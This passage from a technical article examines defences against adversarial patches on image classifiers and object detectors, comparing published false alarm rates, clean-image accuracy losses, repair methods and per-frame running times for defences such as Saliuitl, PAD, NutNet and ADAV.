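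APEX had difficulty with paintings. On a collection that includes cubist and impressionist pictures of people, it located 78.4% of the added patches, but its false positive rate was 27.5%. In one of the cubist paintings, it marked the face. The brushwork resembles a patch, and the object detector often fails to recognise painted people, which also makes the boxes less reliable. Wang and colleagues also show failures on blurred infrared images, in near darkness and with a patch shaped like a person. The outline doesn't help with a person-shaped patch, because SAM can mistake the patch for part of the body.

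Patterned clothing made printed patches slightly harder to remove. With a plain white shirt in a hallway, 1.9% of attacks on the YOLOv3 detector still succeeded after APEX processed the images. The rate was 4.0% with a black shirt, 6.3% with stripes and 7.0% with checks. Wang and colleagues did not report how often APEX marked the striped or checked fabric itself.

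## What false alarms do to clean images

When a defence masks a natural region, it removes part of the image's content, which may make the victim model's output wrong. Hayes reported in 2018 that his defence misclassified 12% of clean images. The defence lowered VGG-19's accuracy from 74.2% to 65.4%, about the level of the smaller VGG-11.

The 12% is presumably the share of correct labels lost, since accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points, which is 12% of the original 74.2%. It can't include every wrong label, because VGG-19 mislabels about 26% of clean images without any defence. In 10,000 clean photographs, the defence would spoil about 880 correct labels. When Naseer and colleagues ran the same defence on Inception v3, it spoiled about 30% of the correct labels.

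### Lost predictions in newer defences

Victorica and colleagues compared Saliuitl with several other defences in 2025. The table gives their single-patch results in percent. "Lost" is the share of clean images with a lost prediction, and "recovered" is the share of successful attacks for which the defence restored the correct output. The victim model is YOLOv2 for INRIA and Pascal VOC, and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

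| Defence | INRIA, lost | INRIA, recovered | VOC, lost | VOC, recovered | ImageNet, lost | ImageNet, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 45.5 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 24.2 | 9.9 | 81.0 |
| PAD | 30.3 | 31.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 20.7 | 88.4 |
| NutNet | 15.2 | 31.8 | 15.4 | 16.4 | 6.8 | 90.9 |
| Feature norm suppressing | 6.1 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 5.5 | 84.2 |
| Saliuitl | 1.5 | 59.1 | 2.9 | 54.0 | 0.7 | 88.7 |
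| Themis | 0.0 | 22.7 | 1.4 | 15.9 | 0.4 | 92.9 |

The rate of lost predictions should be read alongside the recovery rate, because a defence that never alters an image loses no predictions. Themis lost no predictions on INRIA but recovered fewer than a quarter of the attacked images. On ImageNet it had the best results in the table, although the researchers had given it the true patch size. Its recovery rate there fell to 17.9% when images had two patches instead of one.

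The INRIA percentages come from only 66 clean photographs. Themis lost none of them, Saliuitl one, NutNet 10, PAD 20 and Jedi 30. Zero losses out of 66 is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 4.5%. The VOC test used about 1,400 photographs and gave similar rates for most of the defences, so the large differences on INRIA are probably not due to chance.

Victorica and colleagues ran and tuned all the defences themselves, and for each attack they reported the setting with the highest value of recovery rate minus lost-prediction rate. A defence that does nothing scores zero on this measure, and Jedi scored below zero on INRIA at every setting they tried. The measure can also favour a setting that nobody would use. For example, Patch Cleanser, which covers parts of the image in turn and compares the resulting labels, is reported at 59.5% recovered and 57.2% lost on ImageNet.

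The choice of clean images also affects how many predictions a defence loses. PAD's loss rate on ImageNet rose from 20.7% in the test with square patches to 46.1% in the test with triangular ones, and Jedi's rose from 9.9% to 33.3%. The shape of the patch can't directly cause this difference, because clean images contain no patch. However, the tests counted losses only on images where the attack had worked. Victorica and colleagues report that square patches fooled ResNet-50 on 89.6% of the images and triangular patches on 8.9%, so the triangular test probably kept the images whose labels change most easily. The settings may also have differed between the two tests.

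### Why clean accuracy can look almost unchanged

Jing and colleagues found that the defences barely reduced detection accuracy on clean INRIA photographs. With Faster R-CNN as the victim model, mean average precision was 97.1% without a defence, 97.0% with PAD and 96.6% with Jedi. These results seem hard to reconcile with lost predictions in 30% and 45% of the photographs.

Part of the gap comes from counting images instead of objects. Victorica and colleagues appear to count a prediction as lost if the defence makes at least one object disappear. Suppose ten photographs show five people each, and a defence erases one person in each of four photographs. The rate of lost predictions is 40%, but the detector still finds 46 of the 50 people. The counting method can't explain the whole gap, because mean average precision also fell on the same clean photographs. The detector kept only 62.5% of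 its undefended score with PAD, and 63.9% with Jedi.

The victim models also differ, but a third set of results suggests this is not the main cause. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested nine defences on 11 detectors with photographs from INRIA and COCO. One of the detectors was YOLOv2, the model Victorica and colleagues used. Its average precision for people on clean photographs was 82.2% without a defence, 81.5% with PAD and 77.4% with Jedi.

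The choice of photographs doesn't explain all of the lost predictions either. In a test with a patch on every object, the attack succeeded on 179 of the 288 INRIA photographs. On the clean versions of those 179, Jedi lost predictions in 65 (36.3%) and PAD in 45 (25.1%). Even if neither defence had damaged any of the other 109 photographs, Jedi would have lost predictions in 23% of the whole test set and PAD in 16%.

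The remaining differences are in the ground truth and the settings. Victorica and colleagues treated the model's own output on the undefended clean image as correct, so every box above 0.4 confidence counts, including boxes around bicycles and handbags. Their average gives each class the same weight. If the model finds two handbags in the whole dataset and the defence erases both, the handbag class scores zero, which lowers the average as much as missing every pedestrian would. Zheng and colleagues scored people only. Jing and colleagues can't have used the model's own output, because their undefended score would have been 100%, and they describe their INRIA results in terms of detecting pedestrians.

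Jedi's effect on clean images probably depends most on its settings. Victorica and colleagues set the threshold for its autoencoder's output to an eighth, a quarter and a half of the original value, and don't mention testing the original. A lower threshold adds more pixels to the mask. But in the tests by Jing and colleagues, Jedi seems to have left the mask empty for most INRIA photographs, so it could do little harm.

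PAD needs a different explanation, because it had noticeable false positives in most of the attacked INRIA photographs. A pedestrian detector can tolerate many of these. If a person's box measures 100 by 300 pixels and the defence blacks out a face of 40 by 50, it removes less than 7% of the box. The torso, legs and outline remain, so the detector can still draw a box in nearly the same place. Erasing a shop window affects the score even less. However, someone trying to identify the person has lost the face they needed. Jing and colleagues regard such results as unacceptable in practice.

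No one has rerun these defences with one factor changed at a time, so each factor's contribution is unknown. PAD probably does little harm to pedestrian detection at its published settings, but it may do much more where the system must detect every object in the scene.

### Results on 11 detectors

The table shows Zheng and colleagues' results for average precision in detecting people, in percent, averaged across all 11 detectors. The attacks use patches that hide people. Adyolo, like NAPGuard, is a detector trained to recognise patches, and DIFFender locates and repaints patches with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

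| Defence | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 |
| Adyolo | 92.7 | 63.1 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 |
| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 |
| Z-Mask | 91.0 | 56.7 |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 |
| LGS | 86.6 | 71.6 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 |

SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard had almost no effect on clean images. All three learned what patches look like from examples, so they tend to ignore hedges and faces, but they can also miss unfamiliar patches. Against AdvCloak, a patch that wasn't in their training data, average precision was 4.2% with SAC, 18.3% with Adyolo and 52.2% with NAPGuard. Zheng and colleagues then retrained SAC on a wider range of patches, still without AdvCloak, and average precision rose to 71.3%. They don't report whether the retrained version still has little effect on clean images.

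Zheng and colleagues tested a modified version of LGS. They used it only to locate suspicious regions, which they then filled completely, because many current attacks produce smooth patches that LGS's own damping doesn't remove. This change may explain why LGS lost 4.1 points on Faster R-CNN in their test but only 0.7 points in the test by Jing and colleagues, although the two tests also used different photographs.

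Wrong masks reduce some detectors' accuracy much more than others'. NutNet examines only the image, so it should produce the same mask whatever the victim model is. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* reports that NutNet lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.4 points for Faster R-CNN and 6.0 points for DDETR, a transformer-based detector. Jing and colleagues found a similar difference, with losses of 0.1 points for Faster R-CNN and 4.0 for DETR, a model related to DDETR. DIFFender lowered DDETR's clean accuracy by 15.9 points. Clean accuracy on one victim model is therefore a poor guide to clean accuracy on another, even if the defence doesn't use the model's internals.

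Good average precision on standard datasets also didn't guarantee good results with a real camera. Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patches at several distances, angles and light levels, and PAD did worse than many defences it had beaten in the digital tests. It still found the patches, but it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the images.

### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

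Suppose one image in 10,000 contains a patch, and a detector catches 95% of patches and flags 1% of clean images. With π for the share of attacked images, d for the detection rate and f for the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

In 10,000 images, the detector raises on average 0.95 real alarms and 99.99 false ones, so about one alarm in 106 is real. Halving the false alarm rate would improve this to about one in 54, while catching every patch would barely change it.

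For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one clean image in 10,500. To show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit, a tester would need to run it on more than 31,000 clean images with no false alarms. The INRIA test set has 288 images. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a detector on a fixed camera pointed at a hedge may raise the same false alarm all day.

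Automatic repair can also lose more correct predictions than it saves when attacks are rare. On ImageNet, Saliuitl lost 0.71% of clean predictions and recovered 88.7% of successful attacks. If these rates held for every image and one in 10,000 carried an effective patch, Saliuitl would lose about 80 correct predictions for each one it saved. PAD would lose more than 2,300. Saliuitl would save more predictions than it lost only if at least one image in 126 contained an effective patch, and PAD only if about one in five did.

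A defence can still be worth using when attacks are rare. A missed pedestrian may matter far more than a mislabelled holiday photograph, and an attacker chooses where to cause an error. Under these assumptions, Saliuitl would be worth using if a successful attack did more than 80 times as much harm as an ordinary lost prediction, so it could make sense at the entrance to a secure building but not in a photo library.

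### Limiting the harm of a wrong mask

A defence can make false alarms less harmful by changing how it treats the masked region. Black fill and simple inpainting discard everything inside the mask, so if the mask covers a patch completely, the result is the same as wrongly masking that region in the clean image. Recovery rates measured with a known patch position therefore also show how many predictions survive a false positive of the same size and position.

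Hayes used a fast inpainting method in his tests with known positions. It fills the hole from the edge inwards, and estimates each missing pixel u from the known pixels v around it:

I(u) = Σ w(u,v) · [I(v) + ∇I(v) · (u − v)] / Σ w(u,v)

Here I is the brightness, ∇I is its local slope and w is the weight of each neighbour. If the brightness values in a row end in 0.4, 0.5 at the edge of the hole, the estimate for the next pixel based on the last one is 0.6. The method can continue the shading of a wall, but it can't recreate an eye or a number plate.

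With targeted LaVAN patches, Hayes found that repainting 2% of the image left 1 to 2% of predictions wrong, depending on which of three networks he used. The share was 4 to 7% when he repainted 5% of the image, 9 to 12% at 10%, and 29 to 32% at 25%. A saliency map's false positives would probably do more damage than these figures suggest, because the map tends to select the photographed object.

Studies differ on how much the filling method matters. Jing and colleagues kept SATED's way of locating patches and changed only how it filled the masks. The table gives the resulting mean average precision, in percent, on attacked pedestrian photographs.

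| Patch | Black fill | Navier–Stokes inpainting | Text-guided image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | 89.9 | 88.8 | 91.4 |
| P1 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 90.6 |
| P2 | 79.3 | 87.1 | 92.6 |
| P3 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 91.8 |
| T-SEA | 77.2 | 76.5 | 80.8 |

Navier–Stokes inpainting, which extends lines and shading from the surroundings, did better than black fill for two patches and worse for three. The image generator did best for every patch. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted regions across nine defences and concluded that the choice has little effect on detection. Black did better than grey, and the results for inpainting varied between defences. Both comparisons used patches on or near people, so they don't show what happens when a mask falls on a face or a traffic sign.

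A more realistic repair can also make the error harder to notice. If a defence mistakes a shop logo for a patch and covers it with a black rectangle, a reviewer can see that something is missing. An image generator might instead replace the logo with convincing brickwork. The detector may perform better on the image with brickwork, but that image is a more misleading record of the scene.

Another option is to change the suspicious pixels only slightly. Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, describe an ideal defence that moves every input to the nearest image with the properties of natural images. It would leave clean images as they are. Since nobody can define natural images completely, they use three approximate rules:

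1. Black out a large rectangle if it contains fine detail throughout and a depth map shows no strong edges there.
2. Black out a pixel if the window of 9 by 9 pixels around it contains many different hues and strongly saturated colours.
3. Divide all colours into 4,096 groups, and mark a group as unnatural if it has no more than one pixel per training image on average. Replace each unnatural colour with the nearest permitted one.

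The third rule limits the damage from a false positive because it changes a red coat in a rare shade to a slightly different red instead of blacking it out. On 165 test images from CARLA, a driving simulator, this rule changed about 4,800 natural pixels per image, or 1% of the picture. It had changed only 286 on the training images, so the permitted colours fitted the test scenes less well. Mean average precision on clean images still stayed at 44.67%, with each rule alone and with all three together.

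Rounding may have hidden a small loss in that result. All the reported scores are multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be if Feng and colleagues had rounded the scores for three classes to whole percents and then averaged them. A different measure, the share of objects that the model found on clean images, fell from 52.7% to 52.1%.

The gentle rule also added little to the defence. Against an attack designed to avoid the rules, mean average precision was 18.3% with the first rule alone, 36.7% with the first two and 38.0% with all three, so blacking out pixels provided most of the protection. The method needs a depth map. Results from a simulator may not carry over to real streets, where colours vary more.

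*Concept-Based Masking* (2025) blurs the pixels with the highest values in selected activation maps. It reports higher accuracy than Patch Cleanser on both clean and attacked images. But the method selects a fixed percentage of the pixels in each map, so it blurs part of every clean image. Raising the percentage removes more patches but also changes more predictions on clean images.

A defence for an object detector can also limit the harm from false alarms by keeping the detector's original boxes, as Saliuitl does. This helps explain why Saliuitl loses so few predictions on INRIA and VOC. But if a patch makes the detector report a person who isn't there, that false box is kept too.

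## The time it takes to compute a map for every frame

A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds (ms) for each frame. In that time, a defended system has to run the victim model, search for a patch and, if it finds one, repair the image and run the model again. Delays matter most when the system acts on the model's output. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 4 metres in 0.3 seconds.

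### Counting passes through the model

A gradient map needs a forward pass, from the image to the network's output, and a backward pass, from the output to the pixels. The two passes take about the same amount of arithmetic. (In training, the backward pass takes roughly twice as much as the forward pass because it also calculates gradients for the weights.) An activation map needs no extra pass because the victim model already computes the activations in its forward pass.

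The table assumes that every pass takes 10 ms and that the computer processes one image at a time. It counts only the time taken by the passes.

| Step | Forward passes | Backward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model alone | 1 | 0 | 10 ms |
| Victim model plus an activation map, as in Themis or SpaNN | 1 | 0 | 10 ms |
| Gradient map and a second run on the masked image, as in Hayes's defence | 2 | 1 | 30 ms |
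| SmoothGrad map from 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 | 1,000 ms |
| Object Seeker with 60 dividing lines | 121 | 0 | 1,210 ms |
| SentiNet's transplant test with three masks | 600 | 0 | 6,000 ms |

Computing a single gradient map leaves only 3 of the 33 ms available for each frame. SmoothGrad takes 30 times the available time. For each mask, SentiNet pastes the suspicious region and a noise pattern separately onto 100 images, so three masks require 600 passes. *Jujutsu* needs only two passes for its transplant test, but it computes a SmoothGrad map first. In the configuration that Victorica and colleagues tested, Object Seeker divides the image along 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines, one at a time, and covers each side in turn, so it runs the model on 120 altered images as well as the original.

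A graphics processor (GPU) can process many images at once, which shortens these times if it has spare capacity. But pass counts don't include work outside the model, such as joining pixels into regions or inpainting, which often runs on the slower main processor.

### Memory for the backward pass

When running only a forward pass, the computer can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Standard software keeps them all for a backward pass. For a 224 by 224 image, the convolutional layers of VGG-19 produce about 14.9 million activations, which take up 59 MB at 4 bytes each. A forward pass alone needs to hold only two neighbouring layers at a time, or at most 26 MB.

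One small image needs a manageable amount of memory, but computing all 50 SmoothGrad copies together to save time takes about 3 GB. Memory use also grows with the number of pixels, so a single copy of a 1,920 by 1,080 frame would need about 2.5 GB.

A program written only to compute saliency maps could use far less memory. To send the signal back through a ReLU, it only has to store whether each input was positive, which takes one bit per neuron. For the convolutional layers, it needs the weights but not the activations. VGG-19 would need about 2 MB per small image, including a little space to record which inputs were largest in the pooling layers.

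### Measured times

Hayes timed his defence on VGG-19 in 2018. Finding and covering a patch took between 0.17 and 0.39 seconds per image in every test but one, where it took 0.04 seconds. Even 0.17 seconds is about five times the budget for one frame. When he supplied the patch's position, inpainting took about 6 ms for 2% of the image and about 30 ms for 25%, so repairing a large region could use nearly the whole budget even if finding it took no time.

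The defence blacks out the patch, which takes almost no time, so most of the delay must come from finding it. The results don't separate the time for computing the gradient map from the time for joining pixels into regions. The average times also differed by a factor of two between tests that needed about the same work, and the results tables don't name the hardware. These times are therefore a poor guide to the method's speed on a current GPU.

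Victorica and colleagues timed their newer defences on an NVIDIA T4, a modest data-centre GPU, with Intel Xeon processors. SpaNN's time rose almost in proportion to its number of thresholds, because it regroups the strongly activated neurons at each one. The number of patches did not affect the time. Clean images took slightly longer than attacked ones, which the researchers attribute to their more uniform activations: more neurons pass each threshold, so the clustering algorithm has more to group. Since most frames are clean in practice, this is a small disadvantage.

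Victorica and colleagues timed Saliuitl, Themis, Jedi, Object Seeker and Patch Cleanser on the same kind of system. With four thresholds, Saliuitl was nearly as fast as Themis. With more thresholds, it could take longer than Object Seeker or Patch Cleanser. The time scale on their chart extends to 4.5 seconds for object detection and 2 seconds for classification, so it is hard to tell whether any setting meets a 33 ms limit.

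They left NutNet out of this comparison because they considered its overhead negligible, and left out PAD because it was much slower than the rest. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* timed both on images of 416 by 416 pixels. NutNet and PAD restored nearly the same average precision under attack, but NutNet took 71 ms per image and PAD took about 30 seconds, in which a camera running at 30 frames per second records 900 frames. SAC was the fastest at 44 ms, while Adyolo took 62 ms and Z-Mask took 417 ms.

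None of these meets the 33 ms limit, not even NutNet, which is described as a real-time defence in its paper's title. An extra 71 ms is short compared with the seconds that some defences take, but it would limit a camera system to 14 frames a second. The table of timings doesn't list the hardware or show whether the times include the victim model, so a faster GPU might bring SAC or NutNet within the limit.

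Defences that use large generative models are further from being able to run on every frame. DIFFender, which repaints patches with a diffusion model, took more than a second per image in the same benchmark. SATED runs a language model, a segmentation model and an image generator in sequence, and the language model needs a separate pass through its network for each token of its explanation. Jing and colleagues ran their experiments on two RTX 3090 GPUs, but the six measures they propose for judging defences don't include running time.

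### ADAV: comparing each frame with an earlier one

Mu (2024), in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, designed a defence for cars that computes a saliency map only when the detector's output changes suddenly. The defence, called ADAV, protects the YOLOv5s object detector against patches that make objects disappear:

1. Run the detector on the current frame, and compare its raw output with the stored output from half a second earlier. The measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences.
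2. If the error is below a threshold k, accept the output and store it for later comparisons.
3. Otherwise, use guided backpropagation to find out which pixels contribute most to the error.
4. Add up the saliency in regions of 20 by 20 pixels, spaced 5 pixels apart.
5. Cover every region whose total is unusually high with a neutral colour, run the detector again and store the new output.

Hayes's map shows the pixels that support a label, while ADAV's shows the pixels that explain the change since the earlier frame, so a parked car that has been in view for a while should not stand out in ADAV's map.

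The error averaged 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7) when only the later frame contained a patch, and 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2) between two clean frames. If both sets of errors follow bell curves, a threshold of 37.7 would flag about 2.5% of clean frames and miss about 2.5% of attacked ones. Mu instead chose k and the threshold for regions together, looking for the best combined detection accuracy on clean and attacked video.

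The region threshold is meant to protect ordinary frames that set off an alarm:

n = median + λ · Q

The median and the interquartile range Q (the spread of the middle half) come from the current frame's region totals, and λ is a constant. If the median is 10, Q is 4 and λ is 5, ADAV covers only regions above 10 + 5 × 4 = 30. Suppose the car enters a tunnel and the change in light triples every total. The median rises to 30 and Q to 12, so the threshold rises to 90. A region that went from 20 to 60 stays uncovered. Mu expects such changes to leave no outliers.

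This protection is weaker when the real change is compact. A car that pulls out from behind a lorry also changes the output, and the pixels responsible are close together. ADAV could cover the car and then store an output without it. Later frames would differ from that stored output, so ADAV might keep covering the car. This can't have happened often in Mu's tests, because average accuracy on clean video fell only slightly.

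Comparing against stored outputs can also fail if ADAV misses a patch, because it then stores the attacked output as clean. Half a second later, the current output matches the stored one, so the comparison gives no warning. A patch on a road sign looks small at first and grows as the car approaches, and small patches are the hardest for ADAV to detect.

Mu tested ADAV on 240,000 frames from 100 dashcam videos in the BDD100K collection and from copies of those videos with a moving patch added digitally. The table compares ADAV with other fast defences, again on a T4 GPU. Accuracy is measured as mean average precision (mAP), from 0 to 1.

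| Defence | mAP, attacked | mAP, clean | Frames per second, attacked | Frames per second, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| LGS | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.41 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal Defense Frame | 0.20 | 0.43 | 62 | 63 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to the patch. Even a perfect defence could not recover all of it, because the patch at its largest covered almost 40% of the image and hid real objects. The patches were not printed, so the test didn't include the effects of lighting, camera noise or perspective on the patch.

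Without a defence, the detector takes about 16 ms per frame. ADAV's full procedure needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which should take about 48 ms at 16 ms per pass. This is close to its measured speed on attacked video, 50 ms per frame. ADAV can keep up with a camera recording 30 frames a second on clean video, but during an attack it can process only two of every three frames.

JPEG compression was the slowest defence in the table even though it needs no extra pass through the model, because compressing and decompressing each picture took over 100 ms. Timings for LGS vary widely between papers. LGS and the detector together took about 29 ms per frame in Mu's test. In the 2025 benchmark, LGS took longer than NutNet's 71 ms, even though the images were smaller. Differences in hardware and programming can therefore outweigh differences between methods.

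### How false alarms set the average time

A defence that repairs images only after an alarm has a low running time on quiet frames. Its average time depends on how often the alarm goes off:

average time = t_check + q · t_repair

q = πd + (1 − π)f

Here t_check is the time to run the victim model and the check, and t_repair is the extra time after an alarm. q is the share of frames that raise an alarm. As before, π is the share of attacked frames, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

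Suppose the check takes 18 ms and the repair another 200 ms, one frame in 10,000 contains a patch, and the detector catches 95% of patches.

| False alarm rate | Alarms per 10,000 frames | Average time per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 | 18.2 ms |
| 1% | 101 | 20.0 ms |
| 5% | 501 | 28.0 ms |
| 10% | 1,001 | 38.0 ms |

Real patches add only 0.02 ms to the average, and false alarms account for nearly all the rest of the repair time. The average exceeds 33 ms once the false alarm rate passes about 7.7%.

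For patches at or near full size, Mu reports that ADAV had a precision of 83% (the share of alarms that were real), a recall of 95% and an accuracy of 88%. These figures are consistent with ADAV flagging about 466 of 490 attacked frames and 95 of 510 clean ones in every 1,000, a false alarm rate of about 19%. For smaller patches, precision was 71% and recall was 52%, which implies almost the same false alarm rate.

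If 81% of clean frames take 16 ms and 19% take 50 ms, the average is about 22 ms, or 45 frames a second. Mu reports 56. Mu may have averaged the frame rates rather than the times, since 81% of 63 plus 19% of 20 gives 55. Or the clean videos used for timing may have caused fewer alarms. At either speed, ADAV would on average keep up with a camera recording 30 frames a second.

Mu considers a low false alarm rate less important because the second stage may find nothing to cover after a false alarm. This is reasonable for accuracy, but the defence still has to compute the map to find that out, so a harmless false alarm takes about as long as a real alarm.

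Processing a single frame can also take much longer than the average. In the example above, an alarm takes 218 ms, during which the camera records six more frames. Each frame without an alarm then leaves about 15 ms to spare, so the system needs around 12 of them to catch up. If a hedge sets off the alarm in every frame for one second, the computer has 6.5 seconds of work to do and must fall behind, drop frames or skip the repair. An attacker could cause the same delay with a picture that triggers the check, even if it doesn't fool the victim model.

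### Cheaper maps and what they give up

Saliuitl reduces the time needed to handle an alarm by reusing the clusters it found during detection. It can also check whether the next mask would cover half the image before inpainting. On an attacked image, the repair ends when a classifier's label changes, which may take only one or two attempts, but it goes on longer with an object detector. If the detector takes 16 ms per run and there are 20 thresholds, the repeated runs alone could take 320 ms.

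Calculating the average distance between neurons in a cluster can also be slow. In ResNet-50, Saliuitl's feature map has 56 by 56 positions, and all 3,136 neurons pass the lowest threshold. If they form a single cluster, it contains about 4.9 million pairs. When a cluster has more than 1,000 neurons, Victorica and colleagues therefore measure the distances between 1,000 randomly chosen ones, which reduces the number of pairs to about 500,000. This gives an estimate of the average that should be accurate enough to describe the shape of a large cluster.

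A first-layer map is available before the rest of the network runs, so a program could search it while the GPU computes the deeper layers. This would add little delay, but it may propose more natural textures as candidates than searching a deeper layer would. Themis runs the victim model once more for each candidate it checks. With a detector that takes 16 ms per pass, the original pass and one candidate take 32 ms, which barely fits the budget, and a second candidate exceeds it.

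Grad-CAM skips most of the backward pass by stopping at the last convolutional layer, but its map is coarse. Shrinking the image saves time in every layer. At half the width and height, convolutional layers need about a quarter of the arithmetic, but a patch 20 pixels wide shrinks to 10 and covers fewer positions in the feature map. ADAV computes its gradient map on the full image, then saves work by summing saliency over regions spaced 5 pixels apart. A frame of 640 by 640 pixels has 15,625 such regions, compared with about 386,000 at a spacing of 1 pixel. With the wider spacing, the mask may miss the edge of a patch by a few pixels, and the smallest area it can cover is 400 pixels.

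A defence can also reuse a mask for several frames. If each pass takes 10 ms, computing a new gradient map and repairing the image takes 30 ms, while a frame that reuses an old mask needs only the ordinary 10 ms forward pass. Computing a new map every third frame therefore takes about 17 ms per frame on average. But a patch moving at 300 pixels a second shifts 20 pixels in two frames, so the old mask leaves a strip of the patch exposed and covers an equal strip of background. The defence may also miss a new patch for two frames.
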